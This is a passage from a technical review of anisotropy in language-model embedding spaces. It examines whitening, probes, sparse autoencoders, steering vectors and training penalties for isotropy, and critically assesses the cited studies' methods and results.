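Whitening rescales the axes instead of deleting them. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) defines it as a transformation that gives uncorrelated components, each with a variance of 1. One version is

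h′ = Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

which divides the centred vector's component along each principal axis by the standard deviation along that axis. Unlike deletion, this step is reversible, but it changes the angles, which can lose their meaning.

The vectors a = (4, 3), b = (3, 4) and c = (5, 5) from the beginning illustrate this. Whitening stretches the centred cloud by a factor of √3 perpendicular to the line y = x, because the variance in that direction is only 1/3. The angles between the centred vectors, which were 90° and 135°, all become 120°, and all three lengths become √2. Whitening gives any three points in the plane this same arrangement unless they lie on one line, so the angles contain no information about a, b and c. The same holds for d + 1 points in d dimensions.

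When there are many more vectors than dimensions, whitening preserves more of their original arrangement. But it also amplifies both signal and noise along the low-variance axes. If one axis has a hundredth of the variance of another, whitening enlarges it ten times as much.

### When rank-based measures beat cosine

Another option is to keep the vectors and change the similarity measure. A rank-based measure replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then correlates the two lists of ranks. For example, x = (30, 1, 2, 3) and y = (30, 3, 2, 1) have the same large first coordinate, but their other coordinates are in reverse order. Their cosine is 0.996, but their rank correlation is only 0.2, because the 30 counts only as the largest value.

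Parupudi compared 19 such measures on 19 text encoders, using seven datasets with labels for how closely pairs of sentences are related. The score was the rank correlation between a measure's output and the labels. The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001 on the ten encoders with well-spread variance and 0.055 on the nine with concentrated variance. On these nine, the gain was sizable because cosine scored only 0.324, and the rank-based measure alone gained 0.053. GPT-2, which had 41% of its variance in a single coordinate, had the largest gain, 0.148.

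The largest coordinate's share of the variance predicted these gains better than the average cosine between random pairs did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.69 respectively. Uneven variance therefore seems to be more harmful than the offset. The shape of an encoder's embedding space also mattered more than how the encoder was trained. E5-Mistral has concentrated variance and gained from the alternatives, even though its developers trained it for comparison by cosine. Multilingual BERT had no such training and gained nothing.

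Parupudi removed the top ten principal components to test whether the dominant directions cause the problem. In the nine encoders with concentrated variance, cosine's score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. Removing the top components also worked better than switching to the rank-based measure, which scored about 0.377 on the original vectors. In the other ten encoders, however, removal lowered cosine's score by 0.014 because their top components carried useful information, so it is worth measuring the variance first. Even after removal, cosine scored far lower in the nine encoders than in the other ten, where it scored 0.602.

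### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one feature from a hidden state. It computes w·h + b, where the vector w and the number b (the bias) come from labelled examples, and a positive result means that the feature is present. Writing h as μ + e gives

w·h + b = w·e + (w·μ + b)

As with the always-on feature, changing b cancels the constant w·μ. The best probe for a cone is therefore exactly as accurate as the best probe for the same cloud after centring.

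The cone shape can make the best probe harder to find, however. In the narrow cone, the average squared component of a hidden state is 100 along the axis but only about 1/4,096 along any other direction, a ratio of roughly 400,000. Plain gradient descent must take steps small enough to be stable along the axis, and such small steps hardly change the weights in other directions. Centring the hidden states before training solves this problem.

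Uneven variance matters because of regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of w that reduces how much the probe fits noise. Suppose one feature shifts the hidden state by 1 and another shifts it by 0.1. To produce the same output, the second feature needs a weight ten times as large, so its penalty is a hundred times as large. A regularised probe therefore relies more on high-variance directions and may miss a feature with a weak signal. Rescaling the directions removes this bias, but it cannot make a weak signal readable if the noise around it is comparable in size.

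Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, trained regularised probes on uncentred hidden states for 27 concepts, such as male versus female and singular versus plural. The probes averaged above 99% accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, but in Gemma 2 9B they did no better than guessing on 25 of the 27. Acharya and colleagues suspect that the uncentred inputs interacted badly with the model's normalisation. The concepts are unlikely to be missing from Gemma 2 9B, since probes read them almost perfectly in two smaller models. A probe that stopped training too early because of a large offset would fail in the same way.

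### Principal components and similarity scores

Many tools begin by keeping the principal components with the most variance and discarding the rest. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* shows how this can go wrong. It tests four scores that are meant to measure how far a model represents different languages in a shared way. The dominance score takes three steps:

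1. Keep enough principal components to cover 98% of the variance.
2. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the tokens of each language.
3. Count the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.

A second score, local overlap, uses all dimensions and measures how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. The table compares both scores with transfer. Transfer is the average accuracy on five tasks in other languages after training on the English versions.

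| Model | Components for 98% of variance | Dominance score | Local overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The dominance score is high only in models where two components hold nearly all the variance. XGLM, a multilingual model, scores about the same as OPT, whose training data was mostly English, although XGLM transfers much better.

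Probes for a token's language explain the high scores. The probes were right 96 to 99% of the time in the directions that the method discards, but only about 10% of the time in the two components it keeps, which is chance level for ten languages. The dominance score was therefore comparing languages in a plane that contained no information about language, so tokens often fitted the wrong language. Massive activations at the first token may account for the two components. That would also fit this result, since a token's position has little to do with its language.

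CKA between sentences and their translations predicted transfer poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.14. Its values ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models. *A Systematic Comparison* attributes this narrow range to the shared direction of the cone. That is doubtful, because CKA centres the vectors first, which cancels any shared offset.

Uneven variance is a more likely cause, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose two clouds of points in 100 dimensions have a variance of 1,000 along one axis and 1 along each of the other 99. If they agree perfectly along the first axis but are unrelated along the rest, their CKA is 1,000² / (1,000² + 99), or 0.9999.

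Two scores were more reliable. Average neuron-wise correlation compares each coordinate's values on sentences and their translations. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and puts all coordinates on the same scale, so neither an offset nor a single large coordinate can dominate it. Its correlation with transfer was 0.84. Local overlap had the highest correlation, 0.90, and was the only score that still predicted transfer among models of the same family. Centring changed local overlap by only 0.003 on average, so the offset hardly affected which tokens were neighbours. The comparison covered only five model families, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

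### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need a researcher to name the feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels, by learning to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of directions:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has far more entries than h, typically tens of thousands. Researchers call these entries latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is a direction in latent space, so the second line represents the hidden state as a sparse sum of directions plus a constant vector b_dec. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping the number of active latents small.

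The constant vector b_dec supplies the shared component that makes the space cone-shaped. Without it, the SAE would need at least one latent active on every token to rebuild that component. Many SAEs also subtract b_dec from h before the first step, so that the latents respond only to differences between tokens. An SAE can use b_enc to the same effect, since subtracting a constant from h changes every input to σ by a constant.

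A cone can still make an SAE look better than it is. In the narrow example, the shared component makes up 99% of the squared length of each hidden state. An SAE that always returned b_dec would reproduce that 99% without finding any features. A fair measure of reconstruction quality must therefore compare the error with the variance around the mean.

Even with this correction, many SAEs learn dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Researchers have debated whether dense latents are a flaw of the training method. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They took the hidden states, removed the subspace that the dense latents span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary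 latents, the dense ones reappeared. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Part of this result is unavoidable, because training doesn't reward an SAE for reconstructing directions that are missing from its data. But the new SAE also didn't learn dense latents in other directions, which it should have done if dense latents were a by-product of training. This supports the view that certain directions in the hidden states really are active on most tokens.

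Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's activation cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that varies above and below its average. The pairs therefore represent this variation rather than leftovers of the shared component, which would point only one way.

Sun and colleagues found roles for many of the pairs. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others track the part of speech or promote all tokens that begin with a certain letter. Another group reconstructs the first principal component almost exactly. Deleting the top principal components would remove this group and parts of any other pairs that overlap with those components.

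One group of dense latents lies in directions that have little direct effect on token scores through the unembedding table, but it still affects predictions. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more confident, and the effect shrank considerably when the researchers held the scale of the final normalisation fixed. A likely explanation is that a large component in such a direction makes the hidden state longer, so normalisation shrinks the other components and the differences between token scores get smaller. The model can control how confident its prediction is by adjusting this component.

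Whitening can also help SAEs, which learn to rebuild high-variance directions first because they minimise squared error. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened the hidden states before training. The latents then separated features better, and probes using only a few latents were more accurate, but reconstruction became slightly worse. This trade-off is reasonable for interpretability, since a feature's importance to the model need not depend on its variance.

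### Which angles have a meaning

A cosine between two feature directions is informative only if the model's behaviour depends on that angle, and for the unembedding table it doesn't. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that the scores h·u stay the same if we multiply every unembedding u by an invertible matrix A and every final hidden state h by the inverse transpose of A.

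Suppose the difference between "queen" and "king" is (1, 1) and the difference between "roi" and "king" is (1, −1), so the two differences are at a right angle. If we triple the first coordinate of every unembedding and divide the first coordinate of every hidden state by three, all predictions stay the same, but the two differences become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Both versions of the model therefore have the same prediction loss, although the optimiser may favour one of them.

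Park and colleagues therefore propose choosing the inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. English versus French and male versus female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They define a causal inner product as one that makes separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, they assume that among words drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are uncorrelated. A word's language, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leaves a family of possible inner products, of which they use the simplest:

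⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. The result is the same as whitening the unembedding table and then taking the ordinary dot product.

They tested it on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, estimating each concept's direction from pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Related concepts, such as different verb forms or language pairs, had clearly nonzero inner products. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses the method this way and treats values near zero as a sign that concepts are separable.

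*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that near-perpendicular directions are expected in any high-dimensional space. The objection also applies to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to categories such as animals and mammals. After whitening, the same right angles appear for categories filled with random words, and even for an unembedding table of random numbers. They also appear for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions.

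A value near zero is weak evidence that two concepts are separable. As the three points in the plane show, whitening spreads vectors out as evenly as possible, regardless of their meaning. With as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all the token vectors perpendicular. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

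The objection is weaker against Park and colleagues' other results. Random concepts would not produce the clearly nonzero inner products found between related concepts. The interventions don't depend on right angles either. When the researchers added the male-to-female direction to the final hidden state after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". In similar contexts, adding the same direction did not change the choice between "king" and "King".

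### Where concept directions lie

The direction that Park and colleagues added was not the difference between the unembeddings of "queen" and "king". Their theory gives a formula for converting one into the other:

direction in hidden states = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × direction in unembeddings

Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides the component along each principal axis by the variance on that axis. If a difference between unembeddings has equal components along two axes with variances of 100 and 1, the matching direction in the hidden states has components in a ratio of 1 to 100. A concept's direction in the hidden states should therefore lie closer to the low-variance axes of the unembedding table than its direction in the unembeddings does.

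Acharya and colleagues found this pattern in most of the 17 models they tested, using the same 27 concepts. They sorted the axes of the unembedding table from most to least variance and calculated how much of a concept direction's squared length lies along each. Starting from the highest-variance axis, the axes needed to cover half the squared length held 93% of the table's variance on average for directions from hidden states, and 76% for random directions. Differences between unembeddings, by contrast, favoured the high-variance axes in all four models tested for this, while differences between random tokens did not.

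The preference for low-variance axes is less universal than the paper suggests. Every model had a negative value on the paper's main index, which compares a concept direction with one whose squared length is distributed across the axes in the same way as the variance. But random directions also have negative values. Compared with random directions, the concept directions in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B showed practically no preference for low-variance axes, and those in OLMoE-1B-7B favored high-variance axes.

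The method of extracting directions could also have created the effect. Acharya and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of one set of words from that of another. Subtraction cancels whatever the sets share, which may include large components along the top axes. They therefore repeated the test with SAE directions, which involve no subtraction, and found the same preference in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes gave weaker support, with an index of −0.185 in Qwen2.5 3B, close to the −0.175 of random directions.

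This test uses the variance of the unembedding table, measured from the origin, so the first axis can be the component that the token vectors share. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average cosine between token vectors is 0.13, so the mean vector would account for about 13% of the total if all the vectors had equal lengths. The result does not imply that concepts avoid the top principal components of the hidden states, because those may be different directions.

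Acharya and colleagues originally set out to test whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. They aligned the languages with and without whitening, and with a fake covariance matrix that had the right variances but random axes. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real matrix beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time and the fake one 51.0%. Both rates were close to chance, so the particular axes of the covariance matrix made no measurable difference in this task.

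The high-variance axes seem to carry somewhat more grammatical information than the low-variance ones. In six of eight models, a probe identified parts of speech better from the top tenth of the axes by variance than from the bottom tenth, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In two Qwen2.5 models, the bottom tenth gave better results. The paper's title, in which concepts whisper and syntax shouts, exaggerates this modest difference. Probes limited to either tenth scored well below the 78 to 86% accuracy of probes that used the whole space, so grammar is spread over many directions.

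### Steering with an added vector

Researchers can also use a feature direction to change a model's behaviour. In steering, they add a multiple of a vector v to the hidden states while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the most common way to obtain v, which is the difference between two means. One is the average hidden state over texts that express a concept, such as happiness, and the other is the average over contrasting texts. If the averages are μ + m₁ and μ + m₂, then

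v = (μ + m₁) − (μ + m₂) = m₁ − m₂

The shared component cancels in v, as it does in any difference between two vectors from the cloud. Zeng and colleagues note that centring the hidden states first would therefore not change v.

A single mean lacks this advantage because it still contains μ, which lies along the axis of the cone. If ‖μ‖ is 10 and m₁ has length 1 and is perpendicular to μ, the vector μ + m₁ has a cosine of 0.995 with the axis. Adding it to a hidden state mostly pushes the state along the axis, whatever the concept. The vectors for "happy" and "sad" would have a cosine of at least 0.98 with each other, so adding either one would have nearly the same effect.

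*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) solves this by subtracting the average hidden state over a broad sample of text, which leaves only m₁ if that average equals μ. The method is useful when a concept has no natural opposite. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applies it to vectors for whole tasks, taken from prompts that demonstrate the task with examples. It estimates the general mean from text like GPT-2's training data. But the prompts also differ from ordinary text in format, and the subtraction leaves that difference in the vector. Matched pairs avoid this problem to the extent that the two texts in each pair differ only in the concept.

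Zeng and colleagues used 100 matched pairs of sentences per concept, such as "a teacher is sad" and "a teacher is happy", and made similar pairs of images by editing. Sentences and images occupy very different places in UniAR's latent space. After centring, the average happy sentence and the average happy image had a cosine of −0.34. Yet the sad-to-happy direction from sentences had a cosine of 0.47 with the one from images, 30 standard deviations above chance. At UniAR's middle layers, text vectors also steered images 84% as strongly as image vectors did, and image vectors steered text 74% as strongly as text vectors did.

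The cosine between two steering vectors did not reliably predict whether they would have the same effect. For the concept of size, the directions from text and images had cosines between −0.02 and −0.01 in all three models tested. Yet text vectors changed the size of objects in images slightly more than image vectors did, averaged over models and layers. This comparison makes the text vectors look more effective than they were, because image vectors steered images only weakly in two of the models. Image vectors for size had only about a third as much effect on text as text vectors did.

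## Whether a more spherical space makes a better model

Here, a better model is one that predicts text with a lower loss or answers more benchmark questions correctly. One argument for spreading the vectors out is that vectors can represent more things if they vary in more directions. The shared component that produces a cone takes up only one direction, so this argument supports making the variance more even rather than removing the cone.

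The second argument, which does apply to cones, is that contexts are harder to tell apart when their hidden states point in similar directions. Suppose normalisation gives all final hidden states the same length. Two hidden states at a right angle differ by √2 ≈ 1.41 times that length, while two with a cosine of 0.99 differ by only √(2 − 1.98) ≈ 0.14 times. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding with the hidden state, so for an unembedding of a given length, the largest possible change in score is a tenth as large for the second pair as for the first. The model can compensate with longer unembeddings, so the argument needs testing in real models.

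### Dispersion and perplexity

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) tests the link between how spread out a model's hidden states are and how well the model predicts text. The paper measures spread as dispersion, which is 1 minus the average cosine between hidden states, usually those of the final layer. Dispersion is near 0 for a very narrow cone and near 1 for a sphere. The paper measures prediction with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

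One study sorted 100,000 text segments of 512 tokens by perplexity, grouped them into bins and measured the dispersion of the representations within each bin. Bins with lower perplexity had higher dispersion. The pattern held for Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, and for encyclopedia, news and medical text. It was strongest in the deeper layers and emerged mainly through training.

Each comparison is between groups of text within one model. It shows that a model spreads out the hidden states of text it predicts well, but not that models with more spread predict better. Good prediction could also cause the spread. If a model can't predict a text at all, its best guess is the overall frequency of each token. That guess is the same for every such text, so the hidden states can be the same too, whereas confident predictions of different tokens require different hidden states.

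Comparisons between models are less consistent. Li and colleagues report a final-layer dispersion of 0.30 for DistilGPT2, 0.24 for GPT-2 Small, 0.21 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.68 for GPT-2 Large. Larger GPT-2 models predict text better, so the theory suggests that dispersion should rise with size, but it falls across the first three models. Nine Qwen models ranked in the same order by accuracy on mathematics problems as by a different measure, the sum of the average distance between the unembeddings of digits and their average distance from those of everyday words. But those models also differed in size and in how much mathematics they had trained on.

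The researchers also collected 500 groups of 100 Wikipedia passages, with every passage in a group followed by the same ten words. As Llama 3.2 1B trained and its loss fell, distances between the passages' representations grew both across groups and within them, whereas neural collapse would have shrunk the distances within groups.

To test whether spread itself improves prediction, they trained GPT-2 Small with an extra "push-away" loss that rewards spreading the vectors out. The loss mainly reduces the component the vectors share, since their average cosine depends on their mean. One version trained on Wikipedia text alone. The other added Python code and applied the loss only between Wikipedia vectors and code vectors. The table gives test perplexity after 1,000 steps, without and then with the extra loss.

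| Learning rate | Wikipedia alone | Wikipedia, trained with code | Code, trained with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 → 108.2 | 171.7 → 158.8 | 23.8 → 22.3 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 → 93.6 | 175.7 → 150.2 | 22.8 → 20.8 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 166.9 → 155.2 | 22.1 → 20.5 |

The extra loss helped in every case, and the runs in each pair differed only in that loss, so this is better evidence than the correlations. However, 1,000 steps is very early in training, and an early advantage may not last. On Wikipedia alone, halving the learning rate from 0.001 lowered perplexity by 28 points, while the extra loss lowered it by at most 3. The lowest rate tested gave the best result there, so an even lower one might have further reduced the benefit of the extra loss.

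### Languages with little training data

Meyer and Buys asked whether languages with little training data have more cone-shaped hidden states. They ran sentences in 30 languages through nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Developers don't publish their training mixtures, so Meyer and Buys estimated each language's share from its size in MADLAD-400, a public collection of web text.

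In the final layer of all nine models, languages with less data tended to have a higher average cosine and a lower IsoScore. The table gives the range of rank correlations with data size.

| Model family | Data size and average cosine | Data size and IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.88 to −0.95 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Qwen3 | −0.58 to −0.74 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.25 to −0.42 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

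With 30 languages, a correlation beyond ±0.36 occurs by chance about one time in twenty, so the values for Gemma 3 12B, −0.25 and 0.25, are compatible with no relationship. Results were less consistent in earlier layers. A quarter of the way through Gemma 3 4B, languages with more data had higher cosines, with a correlation of 0.80. Amharic, the only language in the study with its own script, did not fit the pattern in any model. It shared no tokens with the other languages.

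This result may be another case of the link between dispersion and perplexity, because models predict text poorly in languages with little training data. Tokenisation could also contribute. Tokenisers tend to cut text in unfamiliar languages into short pieces, and if the same pieces keep recurring, their hidden states will be similar.

In the second half of the study, Meyer and Buys changed the geometry directly. They trained each model further on ten African languages, one language at a time, in three ways: normally, with a penalty on the final layer's average cosine, and with a penalty on a low IsoScore in that layer. Both penalties worked as intended in all nine models. The scores below are percentages on IrokoBench, which tests logical inference, general knowledge and mathematics, averaged over the ten languages. The last column gives the change in average cosine from the original model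 to the one trained with the cosine penalty.

| Model | Original | Normal training | Cosine penalty | IsoScore penalty | Change in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.9 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | −0.49 |
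| Gemma 3 4B | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 | −0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 | −0.18 |

Compared with normal training, the cosine penalty raised scores by an average of 0.06 points and the IsoScore penalty lowered them by 0.02. Meyer and Buys emphasise the five models with at least 4 billion parameters, where the cosine penalty raised scores by 0.12 points on average. They also point to some larger gains in mathematics, such as Gemma 3 12B's improvement from 15.6 to 16.5 on problems without worked examples in the prompt. They conclude that separating individual vectors matters more than even variance, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. The smallest models score close to chance on the inference and knowledge tests, so they could hardly have shown a benefit.

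Only the penalty differed, so this is a well-controlled test of shape in the final layer, and there was almost no effect. Even in Qwen3 8B, where the cosine fell most, the score was only 0.1 points higher than with normal training. One likely reason is that, ignoring normalisation, the shared component of the final hidden states adds the same amount to a token's logit in every context, so it can encode how common the token is but can't help distinguish contexts.

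### Keeping every vector the same length

In the normalised transformer of Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, every embedding, unembedding and hidden state has length 1, and so do the vectors that make up the weight matrices. Attention and feed-forward sublayers no longer add their output to a running total. Instead, the hidden state moves part of the way toward the output:

h ← Norm(h + α ⊙ (a − h))

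Here a is the sublayer's output scaled to length 1, α is a learned list of step sizes, and Norm divides a vector by its length. If every step size is 0.2, h moves a fifth of the way toward a, and Norm then returns it to the sphere. The dot products of h with the unembeddings are cosines, between −1 and 1. With 32,000 tokens, that range would limit any token's probability to about 0.02%, so the model also learns a factor by which to multiply each token's score.

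Loshchilov and colleagues trained models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. To reach the same loss as ordinary transformers, nGPT needed about a quarter as many training tokens with texts of 1,000 tokens, a tenth as many with 4,000 and a twentieth as many with 8,000. Each training step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, so nGPT reached the same loss about 5.6 times faster at 4,000 tokens and 12.5 times faster at 8,000.

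These results are about vector length, and vectors of equal length can still form a narrow cone. Loshchilov and colleagues found that nGPT's token embeddings form clusters instead of covering the sphere evenly. They report that dot products between embeddings tend to be higher in the ordinary model, but that model's vectors vary in length, so this does not compare angles.

An independent test found much smaller gains. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on 5 to 70 billion tokens, after tuning the learning rate for each design. On average, nGPT learned 1.8 times as fast as a standard transformer, measured in tokens. This fell to 1.29 times when the standard transformer also scaled its attention queries and keys to a fixed length, a common technique that nGPT includes. Each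 nGPT training step took almost 10% longer, so nGPT was about 1.18 times as fast when measured in time.

Franke and colleagues also built a version that replaces many of nGPT's exact normalisations with constant factors. It only caps the length of weight vectors at 1, and its hidden states stay near the sphere rather than on it. This version was slightly faster, at 1.4 times the speed of the stronger baseline, so the benefit doesn't depend on exactly equal lengths. They attribute the benefit to control of scale, an explanation that doesn't involve the spread of directions. Every layer receives inputs of similar size, and because hidden states don't keep growing, later layers don't need ever larger outputs to have an effect.

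The approach works in larger models. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) applied it to a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token. The model needed about half as many training tokens as the ordinary version to reach the same loss. But they also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and they warn that the comparison covers the whole training recipe. Within nGPT, one change to the optimiser saved 15 to 20% of the tokens on its own.

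Shigida, Hanin and Gromov found in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) that nGPT's best learning rate changes with model width and training length. For example, training on eight times as many tokens calls for about half the rate. A comparison that reuses a rate chosen for a smaller model could therefore underestimate nGPT.

### A penalty in every layer

Pan and Woodard (2026), in *GeoLAN*, tried to spread out the hidden states of every layer. They trained three Gemma 3 models and Llama 3 8B further on 10 billion tokens of web text, four times per setting, with two extra penalties. The first scales the hidden states to length 1, picks random directions u and penalises

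(variance of h·u − 1/d)²

The variances of unit vectors along d perpendicular directions add up to 1 − R², where R is the length of the mean vector. They can all equal 1/d only if the mean is zero and the variance is even across these directions, so the first penalty acts on both the mean and the distribution of variance. The second penalty discourages low-rank attention patterns.

Pan and Woodard report effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups of runs by the standard deviation between runs. In Llama 3 8B, a measure of how narrow the cone is fell by 1.33 and IsoScore rose by 0.85. In Gemma 3 1B, the same method raised the narrowness measure and lowered IsoScore, both by 1.35. They conclude that this kind of training requires a minimum model size, because small models have too few dimensions and must place different concepts in the same directions.

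The small model's geometry worsened, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was at least as high as the control model's. Only the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, lost accuracy, with an effect size of −1.08. With four runs per group, these effect sizes have a standard error of at least 0.7 if the runs are independent, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The comparison does not isolate shape either, because the control models had a weight decay of 0.1 and the GeoLAN models had none. The first penalty was also extremely weak. Its formula limits it to about 2/d², or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 4,096 dimensions. After Pan and Woodard multiply it by 0.001 and sum it over the layers of Llama 3 8B, it adds less than 10⁻⁸ to a prediction loss of around 2. The attention penalty is far stronger and would add about 10 if every head missed its target by 1. Any real effect of GeoLAN therefore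 probably came from the attention penalty or the lack of weight decay.

### Clusters and isotropy

One objection to isotropy concerns classification. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that a cloud of vectors cannot be both isotropic and well clustered.

1. In a well-clustered cloud, vectors with the same label are close together and vectors with different labels are far apart.
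2. The variance along an axis is half the average squared distance between pairs of vectors along that axis. A high IsoScore therefore requires all pairs to be far apart, including pairs with the same label.
3. A linear classifier works best when all vectors with the same label shrink to one point. Training one should therefore lower isotropy.

They measure clustering with the silhouette score. If a is a vector's average distance to the other vectors in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones.

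Two clusters in 100 dimensions illustrate the conflict. Their centres lie on the first axis, equally far from the origin on opposite sides. The last row of the table is for the cloud of 200 clusters from the earlier test of measures, which has centres in both directions along every axis.

| Clusters | Distance of centres from origin | Variance per coordinate within clusters | Silhouette | IsoScore |
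|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.0002 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With two clusters, better clustering means lower isotropy, because the difference between the centres lies along a single axis. This does not hold in general, as the example with 200 clusters shows. Step 2 is wrong because IsoScore does not depend on the overall size of the variances. Pairs with the same label can be close together in an isotropic space as long as the cluster centres spread evenly.

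Tight clustering conflicts with isotropy when there are few clusters. If K clusters shrink to points, their centres span at most K − 1 dimensions around their mean. The participation ratio is then at most K − 1, and IsoScore is at most (K − 2)/(d − 1). For three labels in 384 dimensions, the IsoScore limit is 0.003. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions has more classes than dimensions, so these limits don't constrain it.

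The paper's experiments used classification tasks with few labels or with combinations of labels. Mickus and Attieh adjusted existing word and sentence vectors to suit linear classifiers for sentiment, logical inference, parts of speech and broad word senses. Silhouette scores rose as IsoScore fell, with correlations from −0.81 to −0.98. Mickus and Attieh did not measure accuracy on new data, where they acknowledge that enforcing isotropy might help by keeping the vectors from fitting one set of labels too closely.

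### Lowering isotropy in fine-tuning

Rudman and Eickhoff changed isotropy during fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns a specific task. Their method, I-STAR, adds an IsoScore term to the loss, computed on the hidden states of all layers together. The term raises or lowers isotropy depending on its sign. In models that fill in missing words, lowering isotropy often gave better results than raising it, across a wide range of tasks. IsoScore ignores the mean, so the experiment changed the variance directly, and the hidden states could still form a cone. The results depended on a stable estimate of IsoScore, which Rudman and Eickhoff got by blending in a larger sample. Without that sample, performance fell by as much as 6%.

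Lower isotropy could help because it reduces the number of dimensions in which a classifier can fit noise. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 vectors into any two groups, even random ones, so it can fit its training labels perfectly without learning anything general. In ten dimensions, it usually can't separate random groups. Bernas and colleagues suggest that anisotropy reduces dimensions in this way, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning succeeds even in low-dimensional subspaces. Some of that evidence concerns changes to a model's parameters rather than its hidden states, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

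### Why the results conflict

The studies changed different properties of different vectors at different stages of training. The table also includes Coupled Adam, which removed most of the shared component from token embeddings.

| Study | Property changed | Vectors and stage | Isolates shape? | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, correlation | none | final hidden states, trained models | no | – |
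| Li and colleagues, push-away loss | mean | final hidden states, first 1,000 steps | mostly | perplexity 1 to 15% lower |
| Meyer and Buys, cosine penalty | mean | final hidden states, further training | yes | +0.06 points |
| Meyer and Buys, IsoScore penalty | variance | final hidden states, further training | yes | −0.02 points |
| Coupled Adam | mean | token embeddings, from scratch | mostly | better in small models, about equal in large ones |
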